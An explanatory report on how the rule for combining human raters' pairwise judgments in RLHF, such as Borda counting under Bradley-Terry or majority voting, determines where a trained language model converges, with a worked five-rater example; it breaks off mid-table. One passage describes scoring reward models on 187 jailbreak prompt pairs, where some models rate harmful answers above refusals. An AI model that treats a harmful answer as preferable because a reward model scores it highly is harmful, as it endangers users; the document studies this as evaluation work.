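# How the Rule for Combining Raters' Judgments Shapes What a Trained Model Converges Toward

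## Raters as voters and responses as positions on a line

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two broad stages. First, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Then developers adjust the model so that people find its answers useful and acceptable. For much of this work, they pay people, called raters, to read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Raters disagree about how blunt an answer should be, how many warnings it needs, and what a fair account of a political dispute looks like. Since the process must still produce a single model, every such training method contains a rule, explicit or implicit, for combining many people's judgments into one target.

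Voting methods combine voters' preferences much as a training rule combines raters' judgments. One of the oldest lessons of social choice theory, the field that studies these methods, is that changing the rule can change the result even when nobody changes a vote. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example in which 23 voters rank three alternatives, A, B and C, and the same ballots produce a different winner under each of three rules. If officials award points for each place in a ranking (the Borda count), C wins. If they eliminate the alternative with the fewest first places and recount, A wins. If they build the order from head-to-head majorities, setting aside the narrowest one where the majorities conflict, B wins.

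### From judgments to behaviour

The standard way to train on raters' judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions, which gives them the starting model. Next, they show raters prompts, each with two candidate responses, and use the raters' picks to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores any response. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

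Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the mathematics. Developers usually fit the reward model on the Bradley-Terry assumption, which ties the chance that one response beats another to the difference between their scores:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of 1 means the better response wins 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Fitting consists of finding the scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The last step then maximizes

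average reward − (1/β) × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β is the training strength. If the optimization succeeds fully, each response ends up with a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(β × reward).

Suppose five raters compare responses A and B. Three prefer A, two prefer B, and all five are certain. The best-fitting score gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Now suppose instead that the five have identical tastes, find the choice hard, and each pick A 60% of the time. On average, the data and the score are the same. In this second case, 0.41 estimates a slight preference that all five raters share. In the first case, nobody has a slight preference for A, and the fitting procedure has produced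 a compromise between two groups on terms that nobody chose.

Halpern and colleagues argue that when raters really differ, reward modelling goes beyond statistical estimation and becomes a form of preference aggregation. Conitzer and colleagues trace this to the assumption that one true reward function lies behind all the judgments and that disagreement is noise around it. Under that assumption, data from diverse people undergo what they call "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

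The last step of training can also exaggerate the raters' majority preference. Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often, and A has a lead of 0.41. At a training strength of 1, the trained model answers A 60% of the time, which matches the three-to-two split among the raters. At a training strength of 10, it answers A about 98% of the time.

The aggregation problem affects only part of a modern model's training. Lambert describes RLHF as one component alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. When a program can check a proof or a piece of code, there are no disagreeing groups of raters to reconcile. The problem arises in training for style, tone, tact and contested values, where no such check exists.

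### Ideal points and the median rater

To predict what a model will converge toward under a given rule, we need a description of how raters differ. The simplest is the spatial model from political science, which represents raters and responses as points. Each rater has an ideal point, the position of the answer they would like best, and prefers the response nearest to it. When all the points lie on one line, preferences are single-peaked, meaning that a rater likes responses less and less as they move away from the ideal point in either direction.

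As a hypothetical example, suppose the line measures how much of a medical answer consists of warnings, from 0 (none) to 1 (nothing else). Five raters have ideal points at 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, and they compare three responses at 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The three raters at 0.1 want a short answer with almost no warnings, so they rank the response at 0 first, then 0.5, then 0.8. The two at 0.6 want a careful answer, so they rank 0.5 first, then 0.8, then 0.

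The central result for this approach is one about voting that the Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948. If an odd number of raters have positions on a line and each prefers the nearer of any two responses, then the response nearest to the median rater, who has half of the others on each side, beats every other response in a majority vote.

To prove this, let m be the median rater's ideal point, x the response nearest to m, and y any other response. Suppose y lies to the right of x (the other case is a mirror image). A rater prefers x exactly when the rater's ideal point lies to the left of the midpoint between x and y. The median rater prefers x, so m lies to the left of that midpoint. Every rater at m or further left therefore also prefers x, and those raters make up more than half of the total, so x wins.

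In the example, the median rater is at 0.1 and the nearest response is at 0. The midpoint between the responses at 0 and 0.5 is 0.25, and the midpoint between those at 0 and 0.8 is 0.4. The three raters at 0.1 are left of both midpoints, and therefore closer to 0, so the response at 0 wins each comparison by three votes to two. An alternative that a majority prefers to each of the others in one-on-one comparisons is called a Condorcet winner.

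The proof assumes symmetric preferences, meaning that a rater minds 0.1 too few warnings exactly as much as 0.1 too many. If the raters at 0.1 strongly object to a medical answer with no warnings at all, they may well prefer 0.5 to 0 even though 0 is closer. Their preferences are still single-peaked, but that alone guarantees only that a response at the median rater's ideal point would beat every other response, and the example has no response at that point.

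Aldrich (2023), in *Duncan Black*, points out that Black's committee avoids this difficulty with an open agenda. Any member can propose anything at any time, so someone, if only the median member, eventually proposes the median member's favourite, which then defeats every alternative. Raters, however, can judge only the responses they are shown. The result also assumes that positions lie on a single line. With two or more independent dimensions, Aldrich notes, the conditions for an unbeatable position are so restrictive that one rarely exists, and majority preferences may cycle.

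### Black's committee and Downs's candidates

People often confuse Black's theorem with a second result about the median. Black (1948) writes at the start of *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making*, "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions". His theorem takes the motions as given and identifies the one that survives all the votes, without anyone in the committee moving toward the centre.

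The second result is that two candidates who care only about winning, and who can take any position, both move to the median voter's position. Suzuki and Vetta (2020), in *How Many Freemasons Are There?*, trace this result to Harold Hotelling, who in 1929 studied two sellers dividing a market along a line and noticed that two political parties would have a similar incentive to converge. Anthony Downs developed the idea for elections in 1957. With the five raters, a moderate-looking candidate at 0.35 loses three to two against a rival at 0.1. No position beats 0.1, so both candidates finish there.

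Black's result fits the part of RLHF where raters compare a given set of responses. The Hotelling-Downs result looks more like the reinforcement learning step, where the model's answers shift toward whatever earns a high score, but the resemblance is loose. Downs's candidates go to the median because each can take votes from the other by moving there. A language model in training usually has no rival, and training raises a score instead of a vote count, so there is no reason to expect the median unless majority contests somehow enter that score. Training also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, while Downs's candidates move freely.

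### Three centres and three kinds of output

A rule that sends the model to the "centre" of its raters could send it to different positions, depending on how the centre is defined. In the example, the median of the five ideal points is 0.1, the mean is 0.3, and the midpoint between the two extremes is 0.35. The median minimises the total distance to the raters, the mean minimises the total squared distance, and the midpoint minimises the distance to the worst-off rater.

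| Position | Total distance | Total squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (median) | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 (mean) | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| 0.35 (midpoint of extremes) | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Response at 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Response at 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Response at 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.55 | 0.7 |

With only three responses available, the winner depends on the choice of centre. The response at 0 is nearest to the median, while the response at 0.5 is nearest to both the mean and the midpoint. The response at 0.5 loses the majority vote even though it does better than the response at 0 in every column of the table, including total distance, which the median minimizes when all positions are available.

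Theorists of voting have not settled on a single centre either. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, sought a counterpart to Black's theorem for several dimensions, where the median fails. They proved that, under certain conditions, no alternative can defeat the mean voter's favourite if a challenger needs a majority of 64%. The five raters happen to behave this way even on a line. A response at 0.1 would beat one at the mean, 0.3, with 60% of the votes, which is enough under simple majority rule but not under Caplin and Nalebuff's. Whether the median or the mean counts as the stable point thus depends on how large a majority a challenger needs.

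Three properties of outputs are easy to confuse. A median output lies at the median rater's ideal point, or as near to it as the available responses allow. An extreme output lies beyond the ideal points of all or nearly all raters. A polarizing output is one that some raters like very much and others dislike very much. The first two properties concern an output's position on the line, but polarization concerns the spread of raters' feelings about it, so detecting it requires knowing how strongly raters feel as well as which response they prefer.

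The response at 0 is median, extreme and polarizing. It is median because it is the available response closest to the median rater, and extreme because it contains fewer warnings than any rater wants. It is polarizing because it delights three raters, who are 0.1 away, but is 0.6 away from two others, the second-largest distance in the example. A new response at 0.1 would be median and polarizing but not extreme. A response with so many warnings that it never answers the question would be extreme but not polarizing, because every rater would dislike it. So reports that training pushed a model "to the extreme" and that it "converged on the median rater" may describe the same result.

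### Where the comparison with elections strains

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare elections and RLHF and find that they differ in almost every respect. An election has a fixed, finite list of candidates, whereas a language model can generate endless responses, and raters see only samples of them. Social choice theory often assumes that each voter ranks the full list, but a rater compares only a few pairs, and nothing guarantees which rater sees which pair. An election selects one or a few winners, while RLHF has to produce a function that can score any response to any prompt, including those that no rater has read.

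Suppose the pair 0 and 0.5 goes to only one of the five raters, drawn at random. The recorded vote then has a 40% chance of contradicting the majority. This evens out over many similar pairs, but only if raters are assigned at random. If the two raters at 0.6 take most of the medical prompts, the data will show a clear majority for more warnings. Every vote will have been counted correctly, but the raters who cast them won't represent the whole group.

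Dai and Fleisig conclude that preference learning contains two problems: extending known judgments to new responses, and combining the judgments of people who disagree. In their view, RLHF researchers have worked almost exclusively on the first. Their own attempt to apply voting concepts to reward models shows how tricky the second is. They adapt the Condorcet winner by replacing the count of voters who prefer a response with the average strength of preference for it, which changes the winner for the five raters. Measured by distance, three raters gain 0.3 each if the answer is 0 instead of 0.5, and the other two lose 0.5 each. The answer 0 wins by head count, but 0.5 wins narrowly by average strength because the losses total 1.0 and the gains total 0.9.

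They also model each rater's reward as a weighted sum of a text's features. If the amount of warnings is used directly as a feature, a rater who thinks some warnings are good will always prefer more, and so has no ideal amount. Black's theorem needs people who can have too much of something they like, so a reward function this simple could not represent the raters in the example.

Halpern and colleagues add another difference between committee voting and reward modeling. A committee's vote is the decision, but a reward model is an intermediate product used to train the language model that users interact with. Even if the reward model combines raters' judgments well, the resulting language model may not.

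A more basic doubt is whether raters' answers are votes at all, in the sense of expressing views the raters hold. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which respondents confidently answered questions on which they had no stable opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that a majority can depend heavily on people whose answers shift from one occasion to the next, though not that the remaining raters were right. They also raise a problem that consistency checks will miss. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can apply their meaning faithfully, but their answers can't be placed on the same line because they measure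 different things.

### Which raters are voters

A rater with firm, stable views is still a voter only if those views are supposed to count in their own right. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play and argues that developers tend to mix them without noticing.

In the first role, raters are an extension of the designers. They apply the designers' preferences to more cases than the designers have time for, so a rater who departs from those preferences has made a mistake. In the second, raters supply evidence about a fact (is this dose correct?) or about what a community thinks (would most people find this offensive?). In the third, raters have authority as a representative sample of the public. They form a kind of "mini-legislature", and their decision gives developers a reason to act even if the developers disagree.

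How the same five raters should be treated depends on their role. If the designers want warnings at 0.6, then under the extension model the three raters at 0.1 are wrong, and the designers may correct or dismiss them. If the right amount of warning is a medical fact, the five ideal points are imperfect measurements of one quantity, and the way to combine them depends on what sort of errors people make. If the aim is to learn what the community thinks, the 60% to 40% split is itself the finding, and Coyne holds that reducing it to a yes or no would discard what was being measured. The raters are voters in the full sense only under the authority model, where Black's majority contest is a candidate for the right procedure as well as a description of what might happen.

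InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established the three-step recipe, is the best-known early system, and it did not treat its raters as voters. Coyne classes it as a case of extension. Its developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. The median preference of a group selected this way reveals little about the public. Anthropic's work that year came closer to the evidence model because it mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

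Coyne advises sorting the tasks into three kinds: extension for tone of voice, evidence for medicine doses and for what people find offensive, and authority for whether a model should take a side in a political controversy. Voting theory therefore has the strongest claim to guide the choice of rule on the contested questions. Coyne does not think this settles the matter in favour of majority rule. Majority rule is the usual starting point, but it is easiest to defend to the losers when there are many votes on many issues and they can expect to win some of them. The two raters at 0.6 never win if the same three raters outvote them on every prompt about warnings.

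## Counting pairwise wins: the standard reward model

In the running example, standard reward modelling favours the response that the two outvoted raters at 0.6 like best, so it doesn't follow majority rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain why in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that a reward model fitted on the Bradley-Terry assumption ranks responses by Borda score, which is the share of its comparisons that a response wins.

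They start with hidden context, meaning anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The most obvious example is the rater's identity, but the instructions the rater was following, the day of the week and carelessness also count. Because the reward model receives only a prompt and a response, it can output only one score for them, even when different raters would have scored the response differently.

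Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) sorted the disagreements in preference datasets into ten categories and traced most of them to vaguely specified tasks or differing tastes in style. More data won't average these differences away, as it could with careless errors.

### Why the scores follow the win count

For one prompt and a pool of candidate responses, let p(x, y) be the share of raters' choices that favour x over y. The Borda score of x is the average of p(x, y) over opponents y from the pool. The theorem assumes free scores, meaning that the fitting procedure can change one response's score without changing any other's.

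Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Write r(x) for the score of x and σ for the logistic function, so that the predicted chance of x beating y is σ(r(x) − r(y)). For a single pair with a score gap of d, the loss that fitting tries to minimise is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

Its slope with respect to d works out to σ(d) − p, the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the best fit, no small change in r(x) can lower the total loss, so these differences must average to zero over all the opponents of x:

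average over y of σ(r(x) − r(y)) = average over y of p(x, y) = Borda(x)

Now let f(t) be the average over y of σ(t − r(y)). This is the same function for every response, because every response faces the same pool, and it always rises as t rises. The equation above says that Borda(x) = f(r(x)). A response with a higher score therefore has a higher Borda score, and the reverse, which completes the proof. (A response "compared with itself" counts as half a win on both sides of the equation, so it changes nothing.)

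If one response wins all its comparisons, it has no finite best-fitting score. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to fix this, and prove that the ordering still holds.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the results came from a Bradley-Terry model, in which each player has one true strength. In 2009 Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues published a version close to the one above. It doesn't need that assumption, so it applies to raters who disagree.

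When the assumption does hold, meaning that a single set of scores fits the raters' choices, counting wins and holding majority contests pick the same response. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the top-scoring response is then also the Condorcet winner.

### Seven wins to six

The five raters are an example of this. Suppose they are all fully decisive and each judges every pair, so each response is in ten comparisons.

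| Response | Wins from the three raters at 0.1 | Wins from the two raters at 0.6 | Total out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The response at 0 is still the majority's choice, but the response at 0.5 has more wins in total because all five raters prefer it to the one at 0.8. The reward model therefore ranks 0.5 first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses an example with the same pattern, in which five people rank three colours.

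Solving the equations for these win rates gives scores of about 1.55 for the response at 0.5, 1.24 for the response at 0, and 0 for the response at 0.8. These scores imply that 0.5 should beat 0 in 58% of comparisons, though it wins only 40%, and should beat 0.8 in 82%, though it always wins. The two errors cancel, so the total of seven wins is still correct, and the proof requires only correct totals.

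*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the general case, in which no set of scores can reproduce the observed win rates. Fitting then finds the scores whose predictions are closest to those rates on average, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but these scores can still predict the wrong winner for a particular pair.

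Reinforcement learning then enlarges the small lead of 0.31. If the starting model gives the three responses equal probability, training at strength 1 produces the answer at 0.5 about 51% of the time and the answer at 0 about 38%. At strength 10, the answer at 0.5 appears about 95% of the time, even though three of the five raters prefer the answer at 0. This depends on the answer at 0.8 being in the pool; without it, the answer at 0 wins by three to two.

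A real reward model is a neural network, so it can't set each response's score independently. Changing its parameters to fit one comparison also changes the scores of other responses. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Luise Ge and others for the simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. In some situations, the fitted model reverses a pair on which every rater agrees, which wouldn't happen if each score could be set independently. The Borda theorem describes the target of fitting, and how close a large network comes to it is an empirical question.

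### Between the mean and the median

The seven-to-six result comes from one small pool. With the spatial model, we can work out where win counting leads more generally, which depends mainly on how reliably raters pick the response they like better. The example below illustrates this under stated assumptions.

Suppose a rater with ideal point t gets utility −(x − t)² from a response at x, and picks x over y with probability σ(η × the difference in utility), where η is decisiveness. If η is very small, every choice is close to a coin toss. Near zero the logistic function is almost a straight line, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4, so the share of choices in favour of x is

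p(x, y) ≈ 1/2 + (η/4) × [U(x) − U(y)]

where U is average utility across raters. Averaging over the pool gives

Borda(x) ≈ 1/2 + (η/4) × [U(x) − average U of the pool]

The last term is the same for every response, so Borda scores rank responses by average utility. With squared distances, U(x) equals −(x − m)² minus the variance of the ideal points, where m is their mean. The best position is therefore m, which is 0.3 for the five raters. Of the three available responses, the best is the one at 0.5, because it is closest to m.

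The squared distance matters here because average utility would peak at the median instead if utility were minus the plain distance. A set of anonymous comparisons does not show which utility function is right.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove a more general version of the link to average utility. For raters of any decisiveness, they show that the win rate lies between two straight-line functions of the average utilities, and the gap between the lines closes as η goes to zero. From this they derive a limit on how badly Borda can do. If utilities run from 0 to 1, the best available average utility is at most

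[(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)]²

times that of the Borda winner. The factor is about 1.002 when η is 0.1 and 1.17 when η is 1, but it reaches 6.4 when η is 5. Indecisive raters thus give the safest results, at least with unlimited data. In practice they are expensive, because at η = 0.1 no win rate differs from 50% by more than 2.5 percentage points, and it takes thousands of comparisons to measure such gaps.

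At the opposite extreme, raters are fully decisive and always pick the nearer response. Let the pool spread evenly over a stretch of the line of length W that reaches well beyond the raters on both sides. For a rater at t, a rival y beats x only if y lies closer to t than x does. The rivals that do so fill a zone of length 2|x − t| around t, so x loses a share 2|x − t|/W of that rater's comparisons. Averaging over raters gives

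Borda(x) = 1 − (2/W) × (average distance from x to the raters' ideal points)

The position with the smallest average distance is the median, so win counting now leads to 0.1.

The scale of warnings can't provide such a pool, because no answer has fewer than zero warnings. But the same five positions could lie on a scale with no natural end, such as formality. With a pool that runs evenly from −1 to 2, the Borda score is 0.87 at the median, 0.84 at the mean and 0.83 at the midpoint of the extremes. With a pool that covers only 0 to 1, the positions 0.1 and 0.6 tie. The derivation therefore depends on the even spread on both sides.

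The two results differ because a rater's influence depends on distance differently in each. When raters are indecisive and utility falls with the square of distance, a rater twice as far away has twice the influence, and the influences balance at the mean. When raters are decisive and the pool is wide and even, moving a response slightly toward any rater wins that rater's vote against the same number of extra rivals, regardless of distance. Every rater then has equal influence, and the balance point is the median, with as many raters on one side as on the other. Actual raters are presumably somewhere in between, and their decisiveness probably varies from prompt to prompt.

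### Why strong feelings count for little

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove (Proposition 3.5) that the Borda score of a response x is its average percentile across raters, where each rater's percentile for x comes from ranking all the responses in the pool by that rater's utility. Because percentiles replace utilities, the intensity of a rater's preferences affects the score only through that ranking.

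A percentile can't exceed 100, however much the rater loves the response. Suppose a rater's utilities follow a bell curve across the pool. Moving from an average response to one that is one standard deviation better raises the percentile from 50 to 84. Moving from two standard deviations above average to three raises it only from 97.7 to 99.9. The two improvements are equally large for the rater, but the first adds 34 points and the second adds about 2. Strong dislikes are compressed in the same way.

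This is harmless if raters disagree in the same way about every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model still ranks responses by average utility when raters' deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for each response, under a mild condition on that distribution. The ranking can go wrong when some responses divide raters much more than others.

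Their example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2, but the answer without it wins 80% of comparisons. Training then leads the chatbot to omit the grant, even though a minority badly needs the information and it only slightly annoys the majority.

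A system that weighed intensity would cater to whichever users have the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note could be quite dangerous. Underweighting strong feelings is a flaw if they reflect a real need, but comparisons carry no information about whether they do.

Pairwise comparisons can't establish that strong feelings exist. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everybody. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, and in another it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. The average favours B in the first population and A in the second, but if raters always choose the response they value more, they split evenly in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no learning method can always recover average utility from comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the proof to raters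 who choose with some randomness, for any continuous choice model, as long as the data contain nothing about who each rater is.

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a more lopsided population. A small minority gets utility 1 from one special response and nothing from the rest, while the majority gets a little utility from every response except that one. The group sizes are chosen so that every pair splits 50–50, so the special response is impossible to find. When each rater supplies a single comparison, no rule can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average utility at η = 5.

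One remedy is to collect a few direct ratings of how good an option is, in addition to the rankings. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) cites an earlier voting result in which this keeps the loss within a constant factor. The number of ratings required grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of options.

### Predicting a spread of scores

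Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeping the comparisons and changing what the reward model outputs. In distributional preference learning, the model predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of one. They built two versions. The first outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which define a bell curve. The second, which they call categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. In the bell-curve version, the predicted chance that A beats B is

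Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fitting again makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The spread represents disagreement due to hidden context, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

From these predictions they calculate r², which is the variance of the responses' mean scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within each response. An r² of 1 would mean that the response text accounts for all the variation in scores. Lower values mean that more of the variation comes from hidden context.

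The first test of the idea used synthetic responses on a line from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response at position a is worth a to everyone. From 0.8 upward, it is worth either 2a or nothing, depending on a hidden variable set by a coin toss. The average utility is a everywhere, so a system that maximised it would go to 1. If the pool of responses is spread evenly along the line, the Borda score is a + 0.1 below the threshold, climbing to 0.9, then falls to 0.45 at 0.8 and recovers only to 0.55 at 1. The ordinary reward model's scores closely followed the Borda curve and departed from average utility, as the theorem predicts. The distributional models gave responses above the threshold a wide spread of scores. A model trained against the ordinary scores would settle just below 0.8 and avoid every response on which the hidden variable matters.

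The second test used reward models built on Llama-2-7B, a small 2023 language model from Meta. The data came from a collection published by Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Here the hidden context is the criterion the rater used, and the two criteria correspond to two voters.

With the original labels, the reward model could infer the criterion from the prompt, since most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time, about as often as the original researchers agreed with their raters.

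They then scored 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair contained one safe answer and one harmful one.

| Reward model | Labels used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
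| Bell curve, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness alone was safe but judged helpfulness no better than chance. The model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher in about a quarter of the pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to Borda aggregation, under which a harmful answer can do well enough on helpfulness to get a higher total than a refusal. The figure is consistent with that explanation but doesn't distinguish Borda from other rules, because almost any way of averaging the two criteria would give a result between 3.7% and 52.4%. The synthetic line is better evidence for Borda, since Borda and average utility would give different results there.

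The r² measure detected the mixture. For the bell-curve version, it fell from 0.89 on helpfulness labels and 0.77 on harmlessness labels to 0.53 on the combined data. For the categorical version, it fell from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41. But inconsistent raters also lower r², so a low value doesn't reveal the cause. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when comparison data can separate lasting differences between raters from indifference that a forced choice hides.

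The fall from 25.1% to 13.4% came from scoring each answer at the 0.01 quantile, a pessimistic value that only 1% of its predicted distribution falls below. Judged by mean scores, both distributional versions did slightly worse than the standard model. One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The bell-curve model gave the harmful article a higher mean than the refusal but also a wider spread, so the refusal scored higher at the low quantile. The overall improvement was 22 of the 187 test pairs, and Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on these reward model scores.

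Using a low quantile changes the aggregation rule from counting wins to avoiding bad outcomes, but a bell curve does this crudely. The curve is symmetrical, so strong approval from some users widens it on both sides. In the invented Pell Grant example, 80% of users rate the information −1 and 20% rate it +10. A bell curve with the same mean and spread has a 0.01 quantile of about −9, although no user rates the information below −1. The response would get a lower pessimistic score because a minority finds it valuable.

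More flexible distributions could avoid this. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) analyses two datasets with repeated human judgments and finds that disagreement often consists of clusters or opposed camps instead of small fluctuations around a mean. Its learned distributions can have several peaks, and this happened more often for responses that raters disagreed about more.

### Does counting wins make models bland?

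Critics have long said that the Borda count favors bland options, which few people love or hate, over distinctive ones. Halpern and colleagues apply this criticism to reward models, saying that Borda selects the response that no subgroup strongly objects to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) suggests, without measuring the effect, that when chatbots feel like "the safe average", the fitting loss may be partly responsible, in addition to any deliberate safety training.

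In theory, a bland response can have the highest Borda score even when another response is better by both majority vote and average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three responses. Response A is worth 10 to 60% of raters and nothing to the rest. Response B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A majority prefers A to each of the others, and its average utility of 6 is more than twice B's 2.8. B still has the highest Borda score, because 90% of raters prefer it to C.

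Zhao and colleagues give an opposite example, in which Borda passes over the compromise with the highest total utility. Their "voters" are three different questions to a model, and the candidates are three strategies for answering, but the arithmetic would be the same for raters. In one set of numbers that fits their example, two voters value A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0, while the third values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. C is everyone's second choice and has the highest total utility, 2.3 against 2.0 for A. But A has four pairwise wins, C three and B two, so Borda picks A.

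The outcomes differ because Borda counts how many places separate two responses in each ranking. Three of the five raters place the response at 0 one step above 0.5, and the other two place it two steps below, so 0.5 is ahead by four steps to three. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, A and C are one step apart in every ranking, so the majority decides. A compromise therefore wins when the people who oppose the majority's favourite also rank other responses above it. With decisive raters and a wide, even pool, win counting led to the median at 0.1. That response is hardly bland, since three raters like it very much and the other two are half the scale away. Borda limits the credit a response can earn from enthusiasm, which helps bland responses in some pools but not in others.

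Zhao and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a language model as the rater. They produced two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one that rechecked and revised its steps and one that went straight to the solution. Gemini 2.0 Pro picked the direct answer in a large majority of cases, under both detailed and minimal instructions. The researchers argue that rechecking is a compromise strategy, slower on easy questions but safer across all questions, and that training on comparisons would remove it. The experiment supports part of this argument, that a rater judging one question at a time tends to pick the direct answer. It didn't test raters who disagreed with each other.

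Measurements of finished chatbots are harder to interpret. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, even though people often disagree about which of several good answers is best. In its best-known example, responses to a request for a metaphor about time reportedly collapsed into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined that example with several methods in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found no such collapse. They argue that much of the reported similarity arises because the answers respond to the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they accounted for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

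Even a confirmed hivemind would not be evidence of blandness, because models could all give the same extreme answer. Strong optimization toward a single score tends to make answers uniform, whichever aggregation rule produced the score, as happened with the five raters when training strength rose from 1 to 10.

Political votes measure a model's position more directly. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums and compared their choices with the actual results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 97.9% of the time, and Grok 60.4%. Grok voted yes on only three proposals and Mistral on eight, and both opposed progressive and conservative changes at similar rates. The centrist models are consistent with convergence toward a safe average, unlike Grok and Mistral, which rejected nearly every change. The study didn't vary how the models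 were trained, so it can't show whether a reward model caused either pattern. A referendum test also couldn't settle the question about Borda, because with only two options, the response with more pairwise wins is always the majority's choice.

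## Majority comparisons: the three-colour experiment and majority-voted labels

A training method can follow the majority by dropping the reward model and training the language model on head-to-head contests between responses, or by keeping the reward model but fitting it only to the majority's choice on each pair. For the five raters, both methods should lead to the response at 0, which three of them prefer to each alternative, rather than the response at 0.5, which has the most pairwise wins counted across individual raters.

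### Red, blue and green

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tested the first approach on populations small enough to check by hand. The prompt asked for a favourite colour, and invented raters supplied the preferences. For each population, the researchers generated 2,048 comparisons. For each comparison, they drew two colours and one rater at random and recorded which colour the rater ranked higher.

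In the main population, two of the five raters rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. These rankings match those of the five raters in the running example if blue is the response at 0, red the response at 0.5 and green the response at 0.8. The experiment used only the rankings, and this report adds the positions.

The researchers started with copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, before any instruction tuning. They trained one copy with standard RLHF, using a reward model and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. They trained another with self-play preference optimization, which compares the model's own answers with each other and doesn't use a reward model.

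| Population | Standard RLHF | Self-play on majority comparisons |
|---|---|---|
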